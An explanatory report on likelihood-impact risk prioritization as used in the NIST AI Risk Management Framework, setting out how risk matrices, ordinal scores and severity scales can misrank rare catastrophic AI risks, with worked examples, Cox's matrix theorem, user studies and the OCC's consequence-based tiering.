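# Prioritizing low-probability catastrophic AI risks with likelihood-impact methods

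## What likelihood-impact prioritization is and where the NIST framework uses it

Likelihood-impact prioritization is a method for deciding which risks to deal with first. An organization lists what could go wrong, rates how probable each event is and how much harm it would do, and combines the two ratings into a priority. Safety engineers, auditors and computer-security teams have used this method for decades. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, included it in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI systems.

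Most entries on a list of risks are familiar problems, such as outages, billing errors and leaked records. Likelihood-impact prioritization is harder to apply to harms that would be enormous but have never happened, including some that people fear from AI.

### The parts of the method

*Likelihood* is the chance that an event happens, usually within a stated period such as a year. *Severity* is the size of the harm if it happens; NIST also calls this impact or magnitude. *Risk* combines the two. A *risk register* is an organization's list of identified risks, with the ratings and planned response for each.

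Suppose the owner of a café keeps a register with three entries (the figures are invented):

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Likelihood rating | Severity rating | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken glassware | 100% | $200 | $200 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Refrigerator failure | 20% | $1,500 | $300 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Kitchen fire | 0.2% | $400,000 | $800 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

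*Expected loss* is probability multiplied by harm, summed over the possible outcomes. Each of these risks has a single bad outcome, so its expected loss is a single product. But the calculation needs real numbers, which most café owners don't have, so in practice the owner would rate each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 3. Such a scale is *ordinal*, meaning its levels have an order but no fixed distance or ratio between them. A severity of 3 is worse than a severity of 1, but the ratings don't show that the harm here is two thousand times worse. The owner can multiply the two ratings to get a *risk score*, or place each risk on a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood against severity whose cells carry priority levels.

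The fire ranks first by expected loss, but the refrigerator ranks first by risk score, with the fire tied with the broken glasses. The rankings differ because the ratings reduce very different numbers to three levels.

Organizations rank risks because they lack the resources to fix all of them. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the AI RMF chapter on basic concepts, states that nobody can eliminate every failure and that organizations that expect to do so waste scarce resources. In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Rev. 1), an older information security publication, prioritization becomes necessary when there is too little money or staff to treat every risk in a reasonable time. Ranking risks therefore also means deciding which ones to leave untreated, at least for now.

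*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, treats the risk registers that lower-level teams keep as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. According to *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), the bulletin that announced the draft, the aim is to let executives allocate resources across competing types of risk. In a large organization, the rating one team enters can therefore affect whether a senior executive ever looks at that risk.

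### The path through the AI RMF

In the AI RMF, NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. For harmful events, it describes risk as a function of the potential harm and its likelihood. These definitions do not specify how to combine the two factors, so an organization could satisfy them by multiplying two numbers, looking up a cell in a grid, or writing out a judgment.

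NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the framework, lists outcomes under four headings: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (context and possible impacts), measure (testing and tracking) and manage (allocating resources and responding). Most of its guidance on prioritization is in four numbered outcomes.

Under Map 5.1, an organization identifies and documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, beneficial or harmful. NIST lists the evidence to use: expected use, past uses of AI systems in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the development team, "or other data". Much of this evidence is about past events. Incident databases have no record of an unprecedented event, so the assessor has to rely on expected use and whatever qualifies as "other data".

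Next, under Measure 1.1, the organization chooses ways to measure the risks it has mapped, "starting with the most significant AI risks", and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure. This is somewhat circular, because the organization has to judge which risks are significant before it has measured them. A risk that looked small at first is therefore measured last, even though measurement might have shown it to be large. The duty to document is a partial safeguard, as is Measure 3.2, under which organizations consider ways to track risks that current techniques can't easily assess. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not make it either high or low, but the Core has no instruction on where to rank an unmeasured risk.

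Organizations rank risks at Manage 1.2, where NIST bases the priority of treatment on "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". The last criterion allows an organization to rank a risk lower because nobody has a good treatment for it, even when its likelihood and impact would put it near the top. That can be sensible, since money spent on a useless treatment is wasted, but the ranking then reflects how treatable the risks are as well as how large they are.

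Manage 1.3 attaches a consequence to the order. For risks that the organization deems high priority it develops, plans and documents a response, which may be to mitigate the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The outcome covers high-priority risks only. For the rest, Manage 1.4 has the organization document the risk that remains, for the benefit of those who acquire or use the system. A rare, severe risk with a low rating could thus pass through all four steps correctly and come out with a line in a document and no plan. (NIST does say elsewhere that development should cease where catastrophic risks are present, but none of these four outcomes includes that test.)

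### A rare catastrophe on NIST's own grid

The Core contains no risk matrix and no rating scale, and NIST declines to prescribe how much risk an organization should tolerate. Users bring their own tools. Nothing in the Core directs them to SP 800-30, but it is a natural place to look, since NIST wrote it and it includes a complete set of scales and a grid for combining them. With the axes swapped, so that impact runs down the side, the grid looks like this:

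| Impact | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high impact | **Low** | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |
| High impact | Low | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate impact | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low impact | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Very low impact | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

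A risk with very low likelihood and very high impact belongs in the top left corner. The cell reads "Low".

NIST describes a very-high-impact event as one that could have multiple severe or catastrophic effects on the organization, individuals, other organizations or the nation. It describes a low risk as one where the event could be expected to have a "limited adverse effect". Somebody who reads only the final column of the register will therefore see a possible national catastrophe described as a limited harm. The harm would not be limited if the event happened, although one could defend the wording as an average over all the years in which nothing happens. An event that is almost certain to happen and would cause a minor financial loss gets the same label.

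The "very low" likelihood rating also covers a wide range of frequencies. For accidents and errors, it includes everything that happens less than once in ten years, so an event expected every 20 years gets the same rating as one expected every 20,000 years.

SP 800-30's two-step method for rating likelihood can raise the priority of a rare catastrophe. The likelihood axis of the grid stands for the chance that an event occurs *and* does harm. Assessors rate the chance that the event occurs, then the chance that it causes harm if it does, and combine the two ratings in a separate table. In that table, a very low chance of occurring and a very high chance of causing harm give an overall likelihood of "low", which combines with very high impact to give a risk of "moderate". If the assessor instead rates the overall likelihood directly as "very low", the same catastrophe gets a risk of "low".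 The higher rating has no basis in probability, because an event can't be more likely to occur and do harm than to occur at all, though "low" may mean something slightly different in the two tables.

Some of this criticism is unfair to SP 800-30, which NIST presents as a starting point for organizations to tailor. It cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise and that a borderline risk has to go into one category or the other, which may significantly affect the ranking. A footnote says that its "likelihood" is only a score, which assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgment. The grid also leans somewhat toward severity, since an almost certain event with very low impact gets "Very low", one level below a rare catastrophe.

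Two other provisions are less favorable to rare risks. When many risks share a rating, assessors are to rank them further by asking questions such as whether one risk would trigger others. These questions are useful, but assessors still compare a catastrophe rated Low mainly with other Low risks. Organizations may also set a level of likelihood "needing no further consideration", so assessors can exclude a rare event below that level before they look up its risk rating.

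The documents don't show how many AI RMF users rely on this grid or one like it. But the grid shows that the problem can arise even when a careful assessor follows official guidance as written.

### What NIST kept from its 2021 concept paper

NIST considered rare, severe outcomes from early on. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, published for comment in December 2021, cited evaluating "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" effects as an example of a challenge unique to AI. For scenarios that could pose catastrophic risks to society, it recommended emphasizing "the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems". It also named the need to keep increasingly powerful AI systems aligned, so that they act as people intend.

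NIST published the final text after the concept paper and two further drafts. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) keeps all four adjectives from 2021 but pairs each with its opposite. For example, an AI risk can be likely or unlikely, and its impact can be large or small. The adjectives had described one especially difficult kind of risk, but in the final text they describe how any risk can vary. The executive summary, the chapter on framing risk and the Core don't emphasize aggregate risk or mention the alignment of advanced AI. The closest remaining passage is Manage 1.4, where NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks.

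The dropped word "aggregate" was useful because rating risks one at a time can hide their combined likelihood. If a register lists fifty independent risks, each with a 1 percent chance of occurring in a given year, every one falls in the lowest likelihood band of SP 800-30. Yet the chance that at least one occurs during the year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent.

The ranking rule also changed. In 2021 NIST described the manage function as prioritizing risks "based on measured severity". By 2023 the criteria were impact, likelihood and available resources or methods. The older phrase may already have covered likelihood, since the concept paper also had organizations assess the likelihood of events, and "severity" may have meant the overall level of risk. But the 2023 wording makes explicit that a low likelihood can reduce the priority of a severe risk.

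### Rare, extreme and unknown

Discussions of catastrophic AI risk tend to run together three properties that can each occur without the others.

An event can be rare, extreme, or hard to assign a probability to, and any one of these can be true without the others. Being dealt a royal flush in five cards is rare but harmless, and its probability can be calculated exactly as 1 in 649,740. Earthquakes that kill thousands of people are extreme, but they happen often enough somewhere in the world to leave a long record. Before a shop launches a new customer-service chatbot, its staff may have little idea whether it will promise refunds it shouldn't once a year or forty times a day, though the harm is small in either case.

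Each property causes a different problem for the method. Rare events need a likelihood scale with enough levels at the bottom to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a million, and extreme events need a severity scale with enough levels at the top to distinguish the loss of a company from the loss of a city. When probabilities are poorly known, assessors need a way to record their ignorance, which a standard matrix lacks. An assessor with solid evidence that an event is rare enters "very low", and an assessor who has never heard of it happening often enters the same. The two entries look identical on the matrix, although SP 800-30 does have assessors describe their uncertainties in the written report.

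A catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system would be extreme, but its probability is poorly known, and it may or may not be rare. Anyone who calls it a "low-probability" risk is claiming some knowledge of the odds, and an organization that gives it the lowest likelihood rating should be able to explain where that knowledge came from.

### Current status of the framework

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF remains the current text, but NIST is revising it in response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to NIST, the White House used the plan to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The four outcomes on prioritization mention none of these topics, so NIST could follow the instruction without changing them. Still, the American Bankers Association and other industry groups wrote to the Commerce Department,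 NIST's parent, in February 2026. They urged officials to preserve the framework's "core structure and functions" while making "targeted modifications", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026).

No revised draft appears to have come out by early December 2026. Work on supplements has continued. The web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* lists an April 2026 concept note for a profile (a document that adapts the framework to one technology or sector) on critical infrastructure. US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI under a September 2026 executive order, so any new draft may use that term. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes that the order leaves previously issued documents unchanged.

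## How risk matrices and scores misrank rare, severe risks

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) gives scales for rating likelihood and severity from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means a chance under 1 percent, and a severity of 5 starts at one death or $10 million in losses. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score between 1 and 25.

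Four invented risks come out like this:

| Risk | Likelihood rating | Severity rating | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of a level-2 harm | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 95% chance of a level-1 harm | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5% chance of one death | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 0.5% chance of a million deaths | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5,000 |

The last two risks have the same score, although their expected deaths differ by a factor of a million. A near-certain harm of the mildest kind also gets that score, and the level-2 harm, which kills nobody, scores twice as high. A risk with a chance below 1 percent can't score more than 5, because its likelihood rating is 1 and the severity scale stops at 5.

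*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of the method, uses the term *range compression* for giving very different risks the same rating. These scales do this at the top severity level, which covers everything from one death to human extinction, and at the bottom likelihood level, which covers everything from 0.9 percent down to one in a billion or less.

This problem also occurs outside AI. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a trade-journal summary of a study of oil and gas risk matrices, describes a scale whose top category is any loss above $20 million. A company using it would give the same rating to a loss just over $20 million and to a $50 billion loss, roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

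### The colours that a consistent matrix can have

Better scales would help, but Cox found a limit on how much a grid can do. He asked which colourings of a risk matrix are logically consistent if risk means probability times consequence. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on a management blog, sets out the argument. Both axes run from 0 to 1, with consequence along the bottom and probability up the side. Green cells have the lowest priority and red cells the highest. The argument rests on three axioms:

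- *Weak consistency.* Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness.* Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one passes through a cell of some other colour, so a slight worsening of a risk can't move it straight from the lowest priority to the highest.
- *Consistent colouring.* Equal risks get equal colours, as far as a grid allows. The curves that join equal risks slope downward while cell borders run straight across or straight up, so complete agreement is impossible, and the axiom demands it only of red and green. A cell gets an intermediate colour if it lies between a red cell and a green one, or if it contains both risks larger than some red ones and risks smaller than some green ones.

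The bottom row of the matrix holds the least likely risks. Its left corner cell is green, since everything in it is both unlikely and mild. That cell includes risks of size 0.01, where size is probability times consequence. Every cell in the row contains some risks smaller than that, because even at the maximum consequence of 1, a probability below 0.01 gives a size below 0.01 and still falls in the bottom row. None of these cells can be red, because a red cell would contain a risk smaller than a green one, which weak consistency forbids.

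So no cell in the bottom row can be red. Betweenness and consistent colouring then rule out the intermediate colours, which leaves green. In the full theorem, as Eight to Late states it, all cells in the leftmost column and bottom row are green, and no cell in the second column or second row is red. Only one pattern satisfies the axioms for a 3×3 matrix in three colours, with green along the left and bottom edges, red in the top right corner and yellow everywhere else. A 2×2 matrix can't satisfy the axioms.

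Under this result, an event in the lowest likelihood band gets the lowest priority even if its consequence is the maximum. The grid in NIST SP 800-30 comes close to this pattern, rating its least likely risks no higher than "Low". A careful designer who wanted the grid to track expected loss could choose nearly the same ratings.

The proof has two conditions that matter for catastrophic risks. One is that the probability axis starts at zero. Suppose instead that the lowest likelihood band runs from 1 to 10 percent, the lowest severity band from $1,000 to $10,000, and the highest severity band from $10 million to $100 million. A risk in the lowest likelihood band and the highest severity band then has an expected loss of at least $100,000, while a risk in the lowest band for both has an expected loss of at most $1,000. The designer can therefore colour the severe cell red. But a risk with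 a 0.01 percent chance now has no row, and if assessors put it in the lowest one anyway, that row in effect starts at zero again. For an event that has never happened, it is hard to justify a claim that the chance is at least 1 percent.

The other condition is that the consequence axis has an upper limit. In the scales of Gipiškis and colleagues, severity 5 has none. Suppose the cell for a near-certain death, which amounts to 0.95 expected deaths, is red. The cell for likelihood 1 and severity 5 then breaks weak consistency if it is green, because it contains the 0.5 percent chance of a million deaths. It also does so if it is red, because it contains a one-in-a-billion chance of a single death, which is smaller than many green risks. That leaves only an intermediate colour, and an executive would learn very little from it because the cell contains both of those risks.

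A designer can still colour that cell red on purpose if they think severity should be enough to set the priority. This severity-first rule is defensible, but a matrix that follows it no longer represents expected loss.

### Registers on which a coin toss does better

Even a consistently coloured matrix leaves most comparisons undecided. The colours guarantee the order of two risks only when one is red and the other is green. On the permitted 3×3 pattern, with risks spread evenly over the grid, only about 12 percent of randomly chosen pairs meet that condition. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare even fewer pairs, under 10 percent.

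An assessor could tolerate a tie between two risks, since it at least shows that more information is needed. Ranking the smaller risk above the larger one is a more serious error, and it becomes more common when the severe risks on a register tend to be rare.

Cox's example uses a 2×2 grid that cuts each axis at 0.5. Risks with both values below the cut are "low", risks with one value above it are "medium", and risks with both above it are "high". Suppose that every risk on the register satisfies probability = 0.75 − consequence, so that worse outcomes are always less likely. Five such risks look like this:

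| Consequence | Probability | Rating | Actual risk (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

The pattern holds for every point on the line. A medium risk has one value above 0.5, so the other is below 0.25 and the product is less than 0.125. A low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, and its product is between 0.125 and about 0.141. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low one. Someone who followed the matrix would put every medium-low pair in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for negatively correlated risks because they can rank them less accurately than chance.

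In many real registers, the more severe risks tend to be less frequent, though the risks don't fall on a straight line. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) attributes this pattern to decades of risk management, which have made serious hazards less frequent. An activity that often killed people would attract regulation, redesign or a ban. Few managers record events that are both rare and trivial, so what remains is mostly frequent nuisances and rare disasters.

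Vatanpour and colleagues then looked for the effect in data on infections from blood transfusion. They took the frequencies of twelve infectious hazards in Canada between 1987 and 1996, mostly among blood donors, and assigned each hazard a severity from 10 (very low) to 100,000 (very high). Because the frequencies differed so much, the researchers used tenfold steps on both axes. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, which is about as unfavourable to a matrix as one could expect.

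The matrix ranked actual hazards better than the theory might suggest. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while risks in the low category ran from 0.003 to 3. The low category spanned a thousandfold range, but the matrix ranked no actual hazard below a less risky one. To produce such an inversion, Vatanpour and colleagues had to generate extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of those points fell in the medium category with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a virus in the low category had an estimated risk of 10. They concluded that organizations should keep using the method to inform decisions but should not let it determine them.

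This test was small, and its severities were judgments. Its scale makes death only ten thousand times worse than an injury that needs little or no treatment, and a different ratio would have changed the calculated risks. Still, the test is a useful check on the claim that matrices are worse than random, which is true of some registers, though nobody knows how many.

Risk matrices have no fixed bias against rare catastrophes. Whether they overrate or underrate one depends on how far the harm extends beyond the top of the scale. In the straight-line example, the rare, severe risks were overrated because consequence could never exceed 0.75 and the fall in probability more than offset the rise in consequence. In the table of deaths at the start, the million-death risk was underrated because its severity rose a millionfold while its rating stayed at 5. The harm from AI risks that people call catastrophic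 extends far beyond the top of the scale.

### Multiplying numbers that are only labels

Another problem with risk scores is that the product of two ordinal ratings has no meaning. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains this using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. Adding and subtracting require equal steps between levels, as in temperature. Statements such as "twice as much" also require a true zero, as in weight or probability. Ordinal ratings have neither equal steps nor a true zero.

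The objection can sound pedantic until one changes the labels. Krisper lists several numberings for a five-level scale. Each of them expresses the order of the levels equally well. The table applies four to a rare catastrophe (lowest likelihood, highest severity) and a nuisance (middle likelihood, second-lowest severity):

| Labels, from the mildest or least likely level up | Score of rare catastrophe | Score of nuisance | Ranked first |
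|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Nuisance |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Nuisance |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (lower is worse) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Catastrophe |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Catastrophe |

The assessors' judgments of the two risks are the same in every row. The order changes only because the template assigns different numbers to the labels. If the labels start at 0, every risk in the lowest likelihood band scores zero, however severe its impact.

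Engineers have long used this kind of arithmetic in *failure mode and effects analysis*. They list the ways each part of a product could fail and rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a high detection rating means the failure is hard to catch. They then multiply the three ratings to get the *risk priority number*. A brake failure with severity 10, occurrence 1 and detection 3 gets 30. A rattling panel with severity 3, occurrence 7 and detection 3 gets 63, so the team deals with the rattle first.

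Krisper points out that the severity scale in this method mixes four kinds of effect: annoyance, loss of a secondary function, loss of a primary function and loss of safety, so a step from 2 to 3 may have little in common with a step from 9 to 10. He also objects that better detection can cut the number sharply while the hazard stays the same. This objection goes a little too far, since catching a failure early does make harm less likely. The real weakness is that lowering the detection score from 10 to 1 always divides the number by ten, whether the inspection catches half of the failures or all but one in a million. An AI developer who felt confident about its monitoring could lower the number for a catastrophic failure from 100 to 10 without any evidence of how often the monitoring works.

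The error is easy to see when the harm from both risks can be measured. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the first is rated negligible in severity and so a medium risk, while the second is rated marginal or critical and so a high risk. Yet the first leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

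Krisper wants organizations to replace risk matrices with methods that use ranges, probability distributions and simulation throughout. He belongs to a group developing such a tool, so he is not neutral, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on his preference.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined whether these flaws appear in the matrices that professionals publish. Their study, *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, appeared in a Society of Petroleum Engineers journal in 2014. According to JPT, they searched OnePetro, a database of petroleum engineering papers, for "risk matrix" and its plural, and got 527 results. They removed 120 papers from before 2000, then kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as a best practice and showed one in use. After they dropped papers that repeated the same example, 30 remained.

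Five of the 30 used descending scores, in which a lower number means a more serious risk, and the other 25 used ascending scores. As the table of labels shows, this choice alone can reverse the ranking of a catastrophe and a nuisance. Thomas and his co-authors call the resulting rankings arbitrary, which seems right, since neither convention has anything to do with the risks.

They also tested how much the ranking depends on where one category ends and the next begins. They held the first category on each axis fixed and used a single multiplier to set the width of the later ones. Changing the multiplier changed the ranking of the risks, and even small changes in the ranges could change it a lot. JPT notes an exception for consequence categories with ascending scores. Ascending scores are more common, which makes the problem somewhat less serious, but changing the likelihood ranges can still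 change the ranking. According to JPT, there is no established rule for setting the boundaries, and many practitioners copy the ranges in their company's manual.

Most of the papers also coloured cells inconsistently, so some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. None gave enough numbers for Thomas and his co-authors to calculate how far the displayed risks differed from the real ones.

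The sample can't show how common these faults are across industries, because it came from one database and consisted of papers that promoted matrices. But choosing such papers should have favoured good examples, since people who recommend a tool in print usually try to show it at its best.

### The case for keeping the grid

Defenders of the matrix say that it gets people to talk, and they rarely claim that it measures expected loss. To place a risk in a cell, a group must say what would happen, how often, and to whom, which brings out disagreements that might have stayed hidden. Vatanpour and colleagues think the method is useful for promoting such discussion. They also quote an international standard on risk assessment that describes it as quick and easy to use. According to the same standard, however, ratings vary a good deal between raters, and a matrix offers no way to add up many low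 risks.

In the comments on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman described a more disciplined use of the risk matrix on a crewed spaceflight program where he said he worked. The program defined the five levels of each axis in specific engineering terms for every class of risk, such as propulsion, and a risk board met to gather data before anything went into the matrix. Alleman objected to multiplying probability by impact because, he argued, both are distributions that single numbers can't represent.

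It is hard to judge how useful the discussion is. According to JPT, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could find no published study in which risk matrices improved decisions, and Cox wrote in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether they do. This lack of evidence for matrices does not show that organizations decide worse with them than with no tool at all.

A technical defence is stronger. Much of the trouble so far comes from levels that are too wide or open-ended, and from multiplying labels that carry no information about size. Logarithmic scales, in which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below (for example, ten times), deal with both.

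If both axes have tenfold steps and their levels are numbered upward from 1, a risk at likelihood level *i* and severity level *j* has a probability between 10^(i−1) and 10^i times the bottom of the likelihood scale, and a harm between 10^(j−1) and 10^j times the bottom of the severity scale. Its expected loss is the product of the two, so it lies between 10^(i+j−2) and 10^(i+j) times the product of the scales' bottom values. The sum i + j is thus a rough logarithm of expected loss, and two risks with the same sum differ in expected loss by a factor of less than 100. If the sums differ by two or more, ranking by sum always puts the two risks in the right order. If they differ by one, the order can be wrong, but only by a factor of up to 10.

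If severity level 1 covers 1 to 9 deaths, level 2 covers 10 to 99, and so on, then a million deaths is level 7. In the opening example, the 0.5 percent chance of one death and the 0.5 percent chance of a million are now six points apart, which is correct.

The assessor has to add the levels, however. If one risk has likelihood level 1 and severity level 7, and another has level 3 on both, the sums are 8 and 6, so the first has the larger expected loss. The products are 7 and 9, so an assessor who multiplies will wrongly rank the second risk higher. According to Krisper, engineers using ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, rate severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales and add the ranks to find how strict the development requirements must be.

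The guarantee also fails for any open-ended level. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the UK's National Risk Register, the government's list of threats to the country, whose 2017 edition used likelihood levels with fivefold steps. Its lowest level covered any chance below 1 in 500. A 1-in-600 event and a 1-in-6-million event would share that level, so the error has no bound. To cover catastrophic AI risks, a designer would have to extend the severity scale to the largest harm anyone takes seriously and the likelihood scale to the smallest chance at which that harm would still matter. Extra levels at the top may also help because Krisper reports that people tend to avoid the most extreme rating available.

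An assessor using a logarithmic scale still has to estimate the likelihood. If they can't tell whether an event has a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million, their estimate is uncertain by three tenfold levels, and the expected loss by a factor of a thousand. The finer scale at least makes that uncertainty visible.

### How people read the axes

A logarithmic matrix is useful only if its readers understand it, and many people find logarithmic scales difficult. In a survey of professional ecologists cited by Sutherland and colleagues, 93 percent correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, compared with 56 percent when both scales were logarithmic. Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomized online experiments to test whether a better design would help.

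Members of the UK public, matched to the population by age and sex, saw either a matrix or a short text about two hypothetical flood risks. The levels on both axes rose in fivefold steps. Eighteen questions then tested whether participants could account for those steps when comparing risks, for instance when judging which of two flood measures had reduced likelihood more.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, one whose cells grew larger toward the top right, or text alone. Their average scores out of 18 were 7.60, 7.20, 7.75 and 7.21, respectively. Only the matrix with growing cells beat the text by a statistically significant margin, and the difference was small. All four groups could read a single risk well enough, averaging between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8 on the basic questions, but they struggled to compare risks, which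 is the task organizations use a matrix for.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested the labels. Half saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the other half saw the same levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Both groups read in the instructions that each level was five times the one before. The first group averaged 7.61 and the second 10.39, by far the largest effect in either experiment. One type of question asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and the second group could read that answer almost directly off the axis. When Sutherland and colleagues excluded those questions, most of the advantage remained.

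The new labels also correct the arithmetic, so an organization that insists on multiplying scores can continue to do so if it adopts them. On fivefold scales, a risk scored 1 × 625 and a risk scored 25 × 25 have the same product and roughly equal expected losses.

The experimental results may not fully apply to professionals, because only a minority of participants had used risk matrices before, and experienced users may respond differently to an unfamiliar format. Each matrix also showed only one or two risks, while a corporate register may have hundreds. Even the better-performing group got only about 58 percent of the comparisons right. When asked which labels they would prefer to use, 42 percent of participants chose the ordinary ones and 35 percent chose the ones that had produced better answers.

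The participants also slightly preferred reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood when both cost the same. On a scale from −1 (always likelihood) to 1 (always impact), the average in the first experiment was 0.09. The shape of the matrix had no detectable effect on this preference.

### A tiering method that leaves likelihood out

One can also remove the likelihood axis instead of repairing it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has come close to doing so for AI. Its framework for bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (published November 4, 2026), takes its title from the government's new term for AI and mainly covers generative systems and agents that act on their own. The framework's overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank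 may classify a use of AI by those consequences, by how much agency it gives the system and by how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

The framework includes an illustrative four-tier method. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the most critical, covers uses where customer or financial impact is possible and the system has significant autonomy. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors that could be relevant to classification, and likelihood is not one of them. The listed factors are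 consequence, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of the system's permissions and its links to other systems.

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent release payments, and its staff estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the agent sends $500 million to the wrong accounts before anyone intervenes. On the scales of Gipiškis and colleagues, this risk has a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5, so it scores 5 out of 25. The tiering method puts the use in Tier 1 because the consequence is large, the payments may be hard to recover and the agent acts alone. It doesn't use the staff's estimate, so the tier would be the same if they had said one in a million.

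This is a clear improvement for rare, severe harms, but likelihood still implicitly affects the choice of tier. Suppose the agent may only draft payment orders and an employee approves each one. The same $500 million could still be misdirected if the employee approves without looking, but the bank might choose a lower tier because the agent has less autonomy and a human is in control. That choice depends on an estimate of how much human approval reduces the likelihood of the worst case, which nobody has had to write down.

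A use's score also depends heavily on how the bank combines the factors. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the method as scoring each use on several factors, and National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the method prescribes no mandatory formula. If a bank rated nine factors from 1 to 4, a use with a 4 for consequence and a 1 for everything else would score 1.3 if the bank averaged the ratings and 4 if it took the highest.

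The OCC framework has no tier above "critical" (Tier 1), so it can't rank a catastrophic failure above a much smaller one in that tier. According to Legal 500, the OCC's own example of a Tier 1 use is real-time credit decisioning. An agent whose failure could wrongly refuse some loans would therefore be in the same tier as an agent whose failure could halt payments across the country. The framework does address rare events in monitoring, which Morrison Foerster reports may cover low-frequency events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners and for the ordinary business of banks, and it creates no new requirements.

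## What severity scales leave out: size, permanence and shared causes

A method that ranks risks by their consequences, as the OCC's largely does, depends on assessors measuring those consequences well. Assessors usually rate them on a scale of a few described levels. Every harm that reaches the top level gets the same rating, however large it is. This is called *saturation*, and it is the kind of range compression that matters most for catastrophes.

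The impact scale in SP 800-30 reaches its top levels at relatively small harms. NIST describes effects as negligible at the lowest level, then limited, serious, and "severe or catastrophic" at High. Its examples of severe or catastrophic effects include harm to individuals that involves loss of life, so a single death is enough for High. The top level, Very high, requires multiple severe or catastrophic effects, but NIST doesn't specify how large they must be. Both a pandemic and a factory accident that kills one worker and causes a major financial loss could therefore qualify.

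NIST also offers numbers for the levels. On its ten-point scale, High is 8 and Very high is 10, so the pandemic scores at most 1.25 times as high as a single death. Even that difference disappears when likelihood is very low, because SP 800-30's grid then gives both levels a risk of "Low".

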